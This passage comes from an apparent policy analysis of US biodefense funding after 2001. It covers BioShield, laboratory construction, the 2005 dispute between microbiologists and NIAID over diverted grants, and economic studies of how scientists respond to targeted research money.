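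Sell and Watson's list of transactions accounts for the whole $2.078 billion. The largest part, $1.612 billion, went to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to take drugs and vaccines through late-stage development. Another $304 million went to NIAID and $137 million to preparations for pandemic influenza. Congress cancelled the remaining $25 million.

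Only the influenza money, about 2 per cent of the fund, clearly went to a hazard other than the original one. BARDA and NIAID, which also received money from the fund, both worked on biological weapons and natural disease, so without their project records the diverted share could be anywhere from 2 to 37 per cent. Congress made these changes itself, so officials were not ignoring its instructions. Most of the transferred money also moved towards research, from a fund for buying finished products to agencies that develop new ones.

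### High-containment laboratories

The Center counted about $1.9 billion that agencies had spent, set aside or requested between fiscal 2001 and 2008 to build or improve at least 20 high-containment facilities. Seven were new laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest of four levels, which is for organisms such as the Ebola virus. The Center expected the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to ask for up to $1.25 billion more for two of these laboratories.

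NIAID paid for much of the laboratory construction outside government. Sell and Watson recorded $899 million for these laboratories, nearly all of it by fiscal 2005. The programme included two national laboratories with biosafety level 4 space, at Boston University and in Galveston, Texas, and smaller regional laboratories at level 3.

Several projects ran late. The Department of Homeland Security first budgeted for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in fiscal 2006, at $23 million, and expected to spend $129 million in fiscal 2008. In early 2012 CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2012) reported that the president's next budget had left out an agricultural defence laboratory, almost certainly this one. The main construction request came a year later. Workers finished the national laboratory in Boston in 2008, but lawsuits and safety reviews over its urban site delayed level 4 research until 2018.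 Scientists were able to study the new coronavirus there in 2020.

Building a laboratory also commits later budgets to running it, whether or not the threat still justifies the expense. The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center in Maryland cost about $188 million to build, including some money that the Department of Homeland Security reprogrammed from other work. It then cost about $30 million a year to run. At that rate, its running costs would exceed the construction cost in a little over six years.

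The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the expansion of high-containment laboratories had gone ahead without a national strategy. Agencies judged their own needs, and none was responsible for deciding how much laboratory space the country required. Without such an estimate, no one can say whether the construction money bought too much capacity or too little. The buildings' stated purpose was biodefense, so the doubt is more about waste than diversion.

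### Fauci's argument for a shared base

Fauci said openly that he expected biodefense money to help against natural disease. In *The Power of Biomedical Research*, Fauci (2003) called nature "the worst bioterrorist", giving HIV, West Nile virus, SARS and monkeypox as examples. He had been more precise at a medical conference the year before, where, according to *A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines*, he said that biodefense money would be spent on biodefense but that the people, expertise and experience were all "mergeable".

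The scientific case is that the immune system and the laboratory methods are the same whether a terrorist or an animal spreads the infection. In *Biodefense*, Fauci (2005) told a Senate subcommittee that researchers had sequenced at least one strain of every pathogen on NIH's lists of bioterrorism threats. They were also studying innate immunity, the body's fast, general first response to infection. A drug that strengthened it might work against many microbes, including ones nobody had anticipated.

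He supported this with the history of HIV. When the virus appeared, scientists knew little about making antiviral drugs. By 2005 they had more than 20 drugs against HIV and were using the same techniques against influenza, SARS, smallpox and Ebola. The example shows that knowledge spreads between the fields, but because the research that helped biodefense was on a natural disease, it is an equally good argument for spending the money on natural infections and letting biodefense benefit.

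The two kinds of work gradually became hard to tell apart. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of Fauci, quotes his 2017 description of their "ultimate indistinguishing" in *Emails detail Fauci’s controversial biodefense legacy*. This was efficient if the shared-base argument is right, but it also meant that outsiders could no longer check how much the institute was doing about anthrax or plague.

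That is the main objection to the argument. A programme with two goals can be credited with progress on either one while a particular threat still has no vaccine or drug. The Center's accounts also show a broader neglect of prevention. Export controls, the securing of former Soviet laboratories and other efforts to stop states and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons received $874 million over eight years, less than 2 per cent of the total.

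Critics disagreed about which way NIAID's priorities had shifted. More than 750 scientists complained in a 2005 open letter that biodefense was drawing money and researchers away from other microbiology. Government Executive (2006) reported that people in industry and Congress accused the institute of "mission creep" in the opposite direction, from basic research into developing products that companies could make. Fauci replied that the institute was helping firms reach the point where they could take over.

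### What the programme delivered

Purchases are a fair test of the objection, because each one was for a specific threat. The main BioShield contracts through 2012 in Sell and Watson's list were these:

| Threat | Main purchases | Contract value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 28.75 million doses of vaccine; about 65,000 courses of the antibody raxibacumab; 10,000 courses of immune globulin | 1,161 |
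| Smallpox | 20 million doses of the MVA vaccine; 1.7 million doses of the antiviral ST-246 | 938 |
| Botulism | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | 415 |
| Radiation | Iodine for children; drugs that remove radioactive metals from the body | 39 |

The country had become much better prepared for smallpox. Fauci told the senators that its stock of smallpox vaccine had grown from 15.4 million doses in September 2001 to more than 300 million by early 2005. That total excludes the MVA doses that BioShield bought later. However, NIH's list of the gravest threats also included plague, tularaemia and viruses such as Ebola, and BioShield had bought nothing specifically for any of them. Existing antibiotics can treat plague and tularaemia, so Ebola was the serious gap. An Ebola vaccine had been in human trials at NIAID since at least 2005. The objection holds on this point, at least for the first eleven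 years.

But narrower instructions would not necessarily have produced better results. BioShield's largest contract, worth up to $879 million, was with a company called VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The agency had followed the purpose Congress named, but the vaccine did not arrive. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006, and $877 million returned to the fund. The stockpile had to rely on an older anthrax vaccine.

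Later epidemics give Fauci's argument more support, although much of what carried over was institutions and legal powers. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, the health department used an emergency power from the BioShield law to allow unapproved products, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* reports that BARDA, which grew out of biodefense legislation, awarded $959 million for antibiotic development between 2010 and 2019. In 2022, American health officials used the MVA smallpox vaccine against mpox, which Fauci had listed in 2003 as monkeypox. Because the smallpox and mpox viruses are close relatives, this is good evidence that a countermeasure can work against a closely related disease, but only weak evidence that it will help against a distant one.

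None of this shows whether the money was well spent overall. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports no known quantitative estimate of how much American spending had reduced the risk of bioterrorism or natural pandemics. It also cites a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. That was less than the federal government spent on biodefense each year. If natural epidemics are a large part of the case for biodefense, then biodefense spending has to be compared with projects like this one, and Fauci's argument does not include that comparison.

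### Why there was no biodefense budget before fiscal 2023

Outside analysts had to add up federal biodefense spending themselves because the government did not publish a total. Each agency negotiated its own budget with the White House Office of Management and Budget, which sent Congress the requests agency by agency. Separate appropriations subcommittees then decided on the programmes in their own areas. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found biodefense work at 15 departments, eight independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution. The law did not require anyone to calculate the combined spending, and the appropriations committees had not asked for it.

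The commission thought that this arrangement protected old programmes, because past funding levels often determined the next year's budget and nobody could compare one agency's work with another's. In 2015 it had called for a single budget. Agencies also had no common strategy to measure spending against until 2018, when the Trump administration issued one that Congress had required. By then many specialists preferred the wider term "health security". *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) used it to cover natural epidemics, accidents, terrorism and major disasters, a category that cost almost $13 billion in 2017.

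Congress finally required the Office of Management and Budget to submit an annual analysis and an integrated biodefense budget with the president's budget, starting with fiscal 2023, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021. The president's fiscal 2023 budget came out in March 2022, but the *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) did not arrive until January 2023. It put the request at $11.3 billion across 16 departments and agencies, with 59 per cent for health and 15 per cent for defence. The total excluded emergency money for COVID-19 and a separate $88.2 billion proposal for pandemic preparedness.

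This figure is not comparable with Sell and Watson's, because they counted the whole of any programme that qualified, whereas the budget office asked agencies to estimate what percentage of each mixed programme was biodefense. The office then sorted the money by function, dividing it equally when a programme served several. About $2.9 billion, a quarter of the total, fitted no category. The report's summary states that about 90 per cent of the money supported preparedness, response or surveillance, but that covers only the money the office could assign to a category, and the share of the full request was 68 per cent. Four years after the strategy and 21 years after the anthrax letters, the line for identifying the source of an attack was blank, although the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported $79 million for biodefense.

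The Office of Management and Budget admitted that its categories were dated and did not match how agencies manage their budgets, and promised to replace them. Estimating what percentage of a dual-purpose programme is really biodefense is still an improvement for anyone looking for diversion, but agencies supplied the estimates themselves, which leaves room for relabelling.

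## Counts of grants and papers in the dispute over biodefense and microbiology

Budget totals show how fast biodefense grew, but not whether other research shrank as a result. The microbiologists who protested in the open letter of early 2005 to Elias Zerhouni, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), tried to settle that question by counting grants. NIAID replied within two weeks with its own counts and reached the opposite conclusion.

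### The letter and its count

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and 758 scientists signed it. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, all of them had received NIH grants or served on the committees that award them in bacteriology and mycology (the study of fungi). They knew the system well and stood to gain if NIH changed course. *Science* published the letter on 4 March. The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005) reported that the signatories objected to "a misdirection of NIH priorities" and blamed NIAID's 2001–02 decision to favour biodefense. They thought the decision also threatened peer review, in which scientists judge one another's proposals.

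The signatories compared fiscal 1996–2000 with the period from fiscal 2001 to January 2005. NIAID grants that mentioned a "prioritized bioweapons agent", such as anthrax or plague, rose from 33 to 497. Grants to study model microorganisms, which biologists use to learn how cells work in general, fell from 490 to 289. Grants on disease-causing microbes outside biodefense fell from 627 to 457. The University of California, San Francisco, where six signatories worked, gave tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia as examples of research that was losing money (UCSF 2005).

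A grant counted towards the 497 if its description mentioned one of the weapons agents, whether or not the laboratory worked on that agent. After 2001 applicants had a good reason to mention anthrax in an abstract, so some of the rise may be relabelling. Relabelling could also explain part of the fall in the other groups, if a team studying a harmless bacterium added a line about anthrax and the signatories then counted its grant as biodefense.

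### NIAID's reply

NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) first criticized the signatories' method. They had relied on four of NIH's study sections (standing panels of reviewers), but 21 panels had reviewed the bacterial physiology grants that NIAID awarded in fiscal 2000, and by fiscal 2004 there were 30. A project that moved to a newer panel would have looked like a lost grant. The signatories had also searched the text of abstracts in CRISP, a public database of funded projects. NIAID pointed out that "plague" appears in more abstracts than there are grants to study the plague bacterium. Finally, they had compared a full five years with a period of four years and four months.

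That last objection is correct, but it explains only part of the fall. If awards are spread evenly through the year, grants on model microbes fell by 32 per cent a year instead of 41 per cent, and grants on other disease-causing microbes fell by 16 per cent instead of 27 per cent.

NIAID then gave its own count of all its research project grants. Non-biodefense grants rose from 2,448 in fiscal 1996 to 3,478 in fiscal 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in fiscal 2005. Biodefense grants rose from 95 in fiscal 2001 to an estimated 887 in fiscal 2005. NIAID blamed the decline in non-biodefense grants on inflation, because each grant cost more while the institute's budget had stopped growing quickly. Spending on those grants still rose, from $1.48 billion in fiscal 2003 to an estimated $1.62 billion in fiscal 2005.

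These figures respond slowly to change because they include grants from earlier years that were still running. NIAID listed 4,117 grants for fiscal 2004 but made only 1,161 awards in that year's competitions. The total is therefore a poor guide to how scientists seeking renewals fared that year.

Success rates were similar in fiscal 2004, at 25.9 per cent for biodefense applications and 23.5 per cent for the rest. NIAID also rejected the complaint about peer review, saying that the central office that handles most applications had no separate biodefense panels and ranked all proposals together on merit. NIAID held its own reviews for special biodefense initiatives, which had money set aside for them.

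### The two counts compared

NIH released better data at a meeting on biodefense and microbiology on 3 May 2005. Its slides, NIH (2005), give yearly awards for the four disputed panels and for their temporary special panels, which review particular sets of applications. The meeting's page, NIH's *Biodefense Microbiology Meeting* (2005), also offered yearly lists of bacteriology grants so that critics could check them.

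| What is counted | Periods | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter: grants mentioning weapons agents | 1996–2000 and 2001–Jan 2005 | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many |
| Letter: grants on model microbes | same | 490 | 289 | −41% (−32% a year) |
| Letter: grants on other disease-causing microbes | same | 627 | 457 | −27% (−16% a year) |
| NIH: awards through the four standing panels | 2000 and 2004 | 222 | 119 | −46% |
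| NIH: the same, with their special panels | 2000 and 2004 | 276 | 242 | −12% |
| NIAID: all running grants outside biodefense | 2000 and 2004 | 3,168 | 3,376 | +7% |

Awards made through special panels probably explain much of the disagreement. The letter's two groups of ordinary microbes total 1,117 grants in 1996–2000, or about 223 a year. The four standing panels made almost the same number of awards, 222, in fiscal 2000, which suggests that the signatories missed most of the awards made through special panels. Special-panel awards rose from 54 in fiscal 2000 to 197 in fiscal 2003, the first year of the large biodefense budget. Standing and special panels together made an average of 276 awards a year over fiscal 2001–2004, the same as in fiscal 2000.

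That does not fully support NIAID's case, because the panels reviewed biodefense and other work together. If biodefense took a growing share of a steady number of awards, ordinary microbiology received fewer. NIH had no comparable figures from before fiscal 2000, so it could not test the letter's baseline. NIH also used the CRISP database, but searched its index terms instead of the text of abstracts. The terms ranged from bacterial genetics to penicillin and included anthrax and plague.

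The signatories' case is stronger when the panels are counted separately. Awards in bacteriology and mycology barely changed, from 157 in fiscal 2000 to 156 in fiscal 2004. But in microbial physiology and genetics, which covers basic research on how microbes work, awards fell from 119 to 86. Applications in that field rose slightly, from 371 to 387, so the success rate dropped from 32 to 22 per cent.

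But NIAID made few of those awards. Most came from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which funds basic biology. That institute accounts for 18 of the 33 lost awards, NIAID for five, and other institutes for ten. Biodefense money went mainly to NIAID, so a transfer within NIAID cannot explain most of the fall.

NIH acknowledged that it was funding fewer bacterial grants but attributed the decline to the end of a period in which Congress had doubled the agency's whole budget. A second protest letter, from 77 NIH staff scientists, also complained that the agency was neglecting basic science. According to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*, the letter avoided blaming biodefense. Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* later set out both sides' data and concluded that they gave no clear picture.

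### What would have happened to the $1.5 billion

The two sides also disagreed about what would have happened without biodefense, so better counts would not have ended the dispute. NIAID maintained that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in fiscal 2003, and comparably less in later years. NIAID said that the administration had already decided to give the money to someone, and that the alternatives were the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which might have been less interested in university microbiologists.

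In fiscal 2003 NIAID had $1.162 billion for biodefense and $2.445 billion for other research. A separate NIH account held another $371 million for biodefense buildings, which brought the biodefense total to about $1.5 billion. If Congress had given NIAID the same budget without saying how to spend it, other research could have received as much as $3.607 billion. If the biodefense money had gone to the Pentagon instead, other research would still have had $2.445 billion. The loss to other research was between zero and $1.162 billion, depending on which alternative one thinks realistic.

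NIAID's alternative is the more realistic one for fiscal 2003, because Congress was responding to an attack and had shown no sign of wanting to spend the same sum on bacteria in general. It is weaker for later years, when the emergency had passed, budgets were tight, and Congress might have been willing to move some of the $1.6 billion a year to other diseases. NIAID did not discuss that possibility.

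The best evidence against displacement is a comparison with the rest of NIH. From fiscal 2001 to 2005, NIAID's budget outside biodefense grew by 32 per cent, and NIH's by 31 per cent. If biodefense had taken money from NIAID's other programmes, their budget should have grown more slowly than NIH's. NIAID preferred to start from fiscal 2000, which gives growth of more than 50 per cent, but most of that growth came before fiscal 2004, while Congress was still doubling NIH's budget. Neither comparison shows whether Congress gave NIH as a whole less for other research because it was already paying for biodefense.

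The signatories described displacement, though they called it "diversion". An anthrax grant paid for with biodefense money serves the purpose Congress had in mind. NIAID came closer to describing diversion when it defended itself by stressing how much of the money had gone to tuberculosis and food poisoning. Whether that was diversion depends on how broadly Congress meant "biodefense", and NIAID's official list of priority microbes was broad, with more than 50 organisms.

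### Gains for some microbes and losses for others

The list largely determined who gained. NIAID reported how much its spending on various infections at outside institutions grew between fiscal 2000 and 2004. Its total non-biodefense budget grew by 46 per cent over the same years.

| Area of research | Growth in spending, fiscal 2000–2004 |
|---|---|
| *Shigella* | 560% |
| *Salmonella* | 270% |
| *Listeria* | 203% |
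| Tuberculosis | 105% |
| Staphylococci and enterococci | 63% |
| Sepsis and hospital infections | 49% |
| Malaria | 40% |

Drug-resistant tuberculosis qualified for biodefense money, as did *Shigella*, *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, which cause food- and water-borne disease. Malaria research grew more slowly than the budget as a whole. NIAID gave only percentages for these areas, so a very large increase may reflect a small starting sum. Still, the pattern fits Fauci's argument that biodefense money would help against natural disease, at least for diseases that were on the biodefense list or close to it.

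The signatories' other concern was model organisms, which scientists study to learn about cells rather than because they make people ill. These organisms have no obvious place on a list of dangerous microbes. NIAID replied that biodefense grants also studied processes common to many bacteria, such as how cells move molecules across their membranes. That helps the science, but a specialist in a harmless bacterium may still have to switch organisms to get the money. Total spending on microbiology could therefore rise while that specialist's field shrank, so both sides' figures could be accurate.

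NIAID also noted that biodefense money had freed general funds for research on other microbes. Its general microbiology budget had paid for work on anthrax and plague until fiscal 2003, when biodefense money took over those grants. In this case, the fungibility of research money worked in the critics' favour. The amount freed was probably modest, since NIAID had spent only $42 million on biodefense in fiscal 2001.

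### The $233 million for an anthrax vaccine

In 2003, biodefense did take money directly from other research. The Bush administration wanted NIAID to develop an improved anthrax vaccine and obtain 25 million doses, for about $250 million. In *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003), Fauci said that the White House budget office had agreed to add the sum to NIAID's budget. Congress removed it, insisting that NIH should not be buying medicines. In *NIAID's Pother Over Procurement* (Miller), Fauci attributed this to a misunderstanding of the word "procurement". NIAID still had to develop the vaccine, which he called "an unfunded mandate".

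The budget office then ordered NIAID to find $233 million in its existing budget. In May, Senators Arlen Specter and Tom Harkin, who led the subcommittee responsible for NIH's money, warned the office not to buy vaccine with fiscal 2003 funds until they had discussed it. The Scientist's *Procurement compromise possible* described a deal that would have let NIAID divert about $60 million instead and spared other research. The deal apparently fell through. Miller's *Vaccine deal turnaround* reported that on 2 July the budget office sent the subcommittee a plan that again took money from other NIAID research.

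Under that plan, NIAID would spend $145 million in fiscal 2003. Infection Control Today's *Infectious Diseases and HIV Physicians Oppose Shifting NIAID Research Dollars Anthrax* reported that half would come from bioterrorism research, a quarter from AIDS research and a quarter from everything else. Fauci said all of the fiscal 2004 share would come from biodefense. Research outside biodefense would therefore lose about $73 million of the $233 million. Representative Henry Waxman and Senator Jeff Bingaman asked for the decision to be reversed.

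The plan went ahead, at least in part. Birmingham reported that by October 2003 NIAID had cut six months from projects funded that year, so a five-year grant lasted four and a half years. The cut, which NIAID called "recycling", saved money immediately by shortening the first year and forced researchers to compete for renewal sooner. It also applied to biodefense researchers. Alex Strongin, who led a team working on anthrax toxin, had asked for five years, received four from the reviewers and then lost another six months to the cut.

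At the start of October NIAID announced two vaccine contracts, $71.3 million for the British company Avecia and $80.3 million for VaxGen, the Californian company whose later BioShield contract failed. CIDRAP News' *NIAID funds further development of new anthrax vaccines* (2003) reported that each contract covered clinical trials and 3 million doses. In total, the government ordered 6 million doses instead of 25 million, for about $152 million. NIH spent $123 million on scaling up the vaccine in fiscal 2003. If half of that came from outside biodefense, as planned, other research lost about $62 million that year, or 2.5 per cent of NIAID's non-biodefense budget.

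Birmingham named the companies as Avecia and Acambis, but Acambis appears to be a mistake. HHS, the federal health department, named Avecia and VaxGen when it announced the first development contracts in 2002. The Scientist's *US cancels anthrax vaccine contract* names the same two companies as recipients of the 2003 awards.

The cut was small, but it contradicts NIAID's statement in 2005 that biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious disease research. Fauci had presented it as a one-time emergency measure. AIDS researchers disagreed. Doug Richman, who directed an AIDS research centre in San Diego, said that recycling had already forced him to close it temporarily in 2002.

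### Papers on anthrax and Ebola

Counts of papers give some idea of what a field produces, as opposed to what it receives in grants. Dias and colleagues (2010) counted papers in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, published in PNAS. Select agents are microbes and toxins that American law controls as possible weapons. The two laws restricted who could handle them and required laboratories to register and tighten security, and many scientists feared that colleagues would leave the field.

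Dias and colleagues compared the research literature on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after the laws. For each microbe, they tracked the number of papers and authors, the arrival of new authors, and collaboration between institutions. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

After 2002 both fields published more papers, attracted more authors and expanded their networks of institutions. This growth in research on two of the named threats is evidence against wholesale diversion. However, authors entered and left the fields faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Output also grew much more slowly than funding, and the number of papers per million dollars of American research grants fell to roughly a fifth to a half of its earlier level.

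The study cannot show how much of that rise the security rules caused, because the money arrived at the same time. A field whose budget multiplies within two years would probably produce fewer papers per dollar even without new rules. NIAID had suddenly received a biodefense budget as large as the one AIDS research took 20 years to build, and Birmingham reported worries that neither reviewers nor applicants had enough experience to use it well. Ariella Rosengard, one of two researchers in the United States known to have worked on a true smallpox virus protein before September 2001, applied for a grant and did not get one.

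The number of papers is also a poor measure of what biodefense money was meant to achieve. A vaccine trial can cost far more than a laboratory experiment and lead to a single paper. Research also often takes several years to reach a journal, so a sudden rise in grants lowers the ratio of papers to grants at first. Some of the extra money may have paid for safer laboratories, but judged by papers alone, that spending would only look inefficient.

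## Statistical studies of how researchers respond to targeted money

The biodefense dispute depended on what microbiologists would have studied without the new money, which neither side could determine by counting grants. Economists have since found better ways to estimate this. Some compare researchers or fields that were similar except that one happened to receive more money. Others use scientists' choices to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change what they study. Much of this evidence comes from NIH, whose records cover failed applications as well as successful ones.

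### The price of a change of subject

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much a funder must offer before a scientist changes direction. He looked at NIH's requests for applications, targeted calls that each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. He concluded that even a small change in direction is expensive.

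He measured the distance between topics with an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the American government's index of biomedical papers. For two documents *a* and *b*, the algorithm adds up a score over every topic *j*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

The weight *w* increases with how often a document uses the topic and is proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. Sharing a rare topic therefore adds more to the score than sharing a common one. A topic that is a hundredth as common as another gets ten times the weight in each document, so sharing it adds a hundred times as much.

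In his online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys and is choosing a next project. One option is a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, which is very close to the last project. Another is a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, which is about as far from the last project as the average NIH applicant's next project would be. The two options differ by one standard deviation on the similarity scale. Myers estimates that the virologist would want four times as much grant money to choose the second, even though the two look like the same job to an outsider.

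Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which put the increase at about $1 million a year. That implies a rise from roughly $330,000 to $1.3 million a year. These are expected amounts, so part of the increase could come from a better chance of winning funding.

Myers based the estimate on which scientists applied to which calls. His data cover 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in about one pair in 1,800. In his model, that choice depends on the similarity between the scientist's past papers and the call, the money on offer and the number of rivals the scientist would expect. Dividing the effect of money by the effect of similarity gives the rate at which scientists trade one for the other.

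Larger sums attract more rivals, who deter some scientists from applying, so an uncorrected estimate understates the effect of money. To correct for this, Myers predicted the number of rivals from how similar their past work was to the call, which should affect a scientist's decision only through the competition it creates. The correction raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 per cent. Even so, a one-standard-deviation increase in the similarity of a scientist's own past work to the call raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in money, depending on the version of the model.

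The response is also concentrated among the researchers closest to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th. Myers counted about 140,000 potential applicants, so the top percentile is about 1,400 people.

The main weakness of the estimate is that NIH does not choose its topics at random. Staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what they fund. Scientists may have avoided those topics for reasons other than distance, in which case the model could exaggerate the cost of moving. Requests from Congress may have the opposite effect, because disease lobbies tend to be active where the scientific opportunities are good. The study also covers established researchers and calls of a few million dollars, so it cannot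 be used to estimate how many students would choose a field that suddenly had $1 billion.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) then compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. By his estimate, a scientist would expect about $4 million to change 30 per cent of their research, more than NIH pays under any of its common grants.

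Myers found, however, that the productivity of the scientists who apply for targeted grants may more than offset the grants' extra cost. In his analysis with the most controls, winning either a targeted or an open grant raised the average standing of the journals a scientist published in by about 7 per cent. Most of the applications dated from around fiscal 2004, when the same agency was receiving large amounts of biodefense money.

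### Lost impact after a change of direction

A scientist who does move may also do less influential work, at least for a while. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues examined this in millions of papers and patents. They measured a change of direction by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author cited before. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally would score 0.5.

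A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. About 7 per cent of the papers closest to the author's earlier work met that standard, against about 2 per cent of those furthest from it. This drop in impact appeared in almost every field and had grown steeper over five decades.

Weaker researchers might change subjects more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared researchers with themselves at other times. They then looked at two kinds of event that led researchers to change subjects. Retractions forced scientists who had built on the withdrawn papers to look elsewhere, and COVID-19 drew in researchers from distant fields within months. Papers on the pandemic received more citations than other papers, but among them, too, those whose authors had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse.

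Pandemic funding is the closest example in these studies to money given after an incident, but the pandemic also brought urgency, public attention and closed laboratories, and nobody can separate their effects from those of the money. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success in an emergency, because a chemist who moves into a new field and solves one practical problem may contribute a great deal but receive few citations.

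*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of the working-paper version, raised other doubts. The evaluator thought the study had not explored enough of the benefits of pivoting and that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Someone who starts citing different journals may still be working on much the same problem.

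Myers found no such penalty for targeted grants, which is in some tension with this result. The most likely explanation is that his grant winners had not moved far from their earlier research, since scientists already close to the topic were by far the most likely to apply.

### Patents for a different disease

Both studies follow researchers, but targeted money can also be studied by following the knowledge it pays for, which may be useful outside the area the funder intended. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traced NIH grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and then to the drug and biotechnology companies' patents that cited those papers. It covered patents from 1980 to 2012 and identified each grant's disease by the institute that funded it.

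NIH might give more money to fields that are about to produce patents anyway, so the study relies on differences in funding that are partly due to luck. Each institute must normally fund applications in order of rank until its budget runs out, and those just above the cutoff are much like those just below it. In the paper's example, two areas of cancer research each have five applications near the cutoff, worth $2 million apiece. Chance would give each area $5 million on average. If one receives $4 million and the other $6 million, the difference has little to do with the areas' promise, and any later difference in patents is probably an effect of the money.

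On this basis, another $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents. The standard error is about 1.4, so the true number could be close to zero or above five. A second method, which relies less on chance and more on statistical controls, gave 3.2 with a much smaller margin of error. Neither result suggests that public money merely replaced private research.

Half of the patents that resulted from the grants were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted. In *Why researchers change direction*, Josie Coburn, who studies research funding, cites three studies from 2024 with similar results, in which research in one area led to advances in another more than half of the time.

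This finding supports counting benefits broadly. At the rates above, $100 million of cancer funding would produce about 27 patents. An auditor who counted only cancer patents would miss half of them, and might conclude that scientists had diverted half the money when every grant had gone to cancer research. The finding supports Fauci's shared-base argument better than his own example of HIV drugs does, because it covers NIH research in general rather than one success.

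The spread of results to other diseases does not justify an agency spending the money on another disease from the start. The institute responsible for the disease had funded every grant in the study, and the results spread afterwards. A legislator who cares only about the named disease also gets half as much from each dollar as the total suggests.

Two features of the study's design limit how far its results apply to incident money. Azoulay and colleagues left out grants made through targeted calls because special panels reviewed them. Research on a narrower topic, which such calls fund, may spread less. The windfall funding also went to applications that scientists had already submitted, so the main estimate leaves out anyone whom an announced programme would have drawn into the field.

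### Relabelling before and after the award

Myers's data offer a partial test of relabelling. If applicants had only borrowed the language of a call, the winners' later papers would have been no closer to its topic than those of comparable losers. They were closer, so at least some of the money changed what people studied. But this result is an average, and a minority of winners may have changed nothing. The algorithm also compares wording, so a team that used the call's terms in its abstracts as well as its application would appear to have changed topic even if it had not.

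How far applicants proposed to move from their earlier work also did not match one for one how far the call required them to move. An analyst who classified grants by the call's title would therefore misjudge how far the recipients had moved. Comparing each project with the team's earlier papers is a better check, and it could be used in any field with public abstracts.

A call for proposals may be broader than the event that prompted it. During the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress named the virus in a report on NIH's appropriation, and NIH then sought a Zika vaccine through a call for "Countermeasures Against Select Pathogens", which also covered drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. A grant for work on one of those bacteria would have met the call's terms without any misrepresentation. Myers mentions the case to show that NIH rarely aims a call at a single topic, even when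 Congress names one.

Projects also change after the award. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers in several countries and found that projects often changed direction between grant and publication. Almost all of the researchers mentioned chance discoveries. Some described institutions that suddenly changed their priorities, for example by moving malaria researchers to COVID-19. So a paper that does not match its grant may reflect relabelling, or a failed experiment that led to a better line of research.

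Interviews with 21 people cannot show how often either happens, and scientists may prefer to remember serendipity. Coburn thinks funders should allow more of these changes. One interviewee compared funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and jeeps, which can explore. For an agency with incident money, the drawback of flexible funding is that researchers can also use it to return to their old subject.

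### Governments that replace their own money

The best-known estimates of fungibility come from studies of foreign aid. In *Public financing of health in developing countries* (*Lancet*, 2010), Lu, Schneider and colleagues asked whether governments cut their own health spending when donors gave them money for health. They compared developing countries from 1995 to 2006. Because poor health or a weak economy could affect both aid and spending, they used earlier values of the same variables to try to isolate the effect of aid.

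A government's own health spending fell by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid it received, depending on the data. At the upper figure, the government's total health spending would fall, even counting the aid. Aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with higher government health spending.

Batniji and Bendavid (2012), in *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?*, reanalysed the data. The two main sources of data on government spending, the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund, often disagreed about the same country. After excluding conflicting and outlying figures, they no longer found a statistically significant reduction in government health spending. They argued that the evidence was too weak to guide policy.

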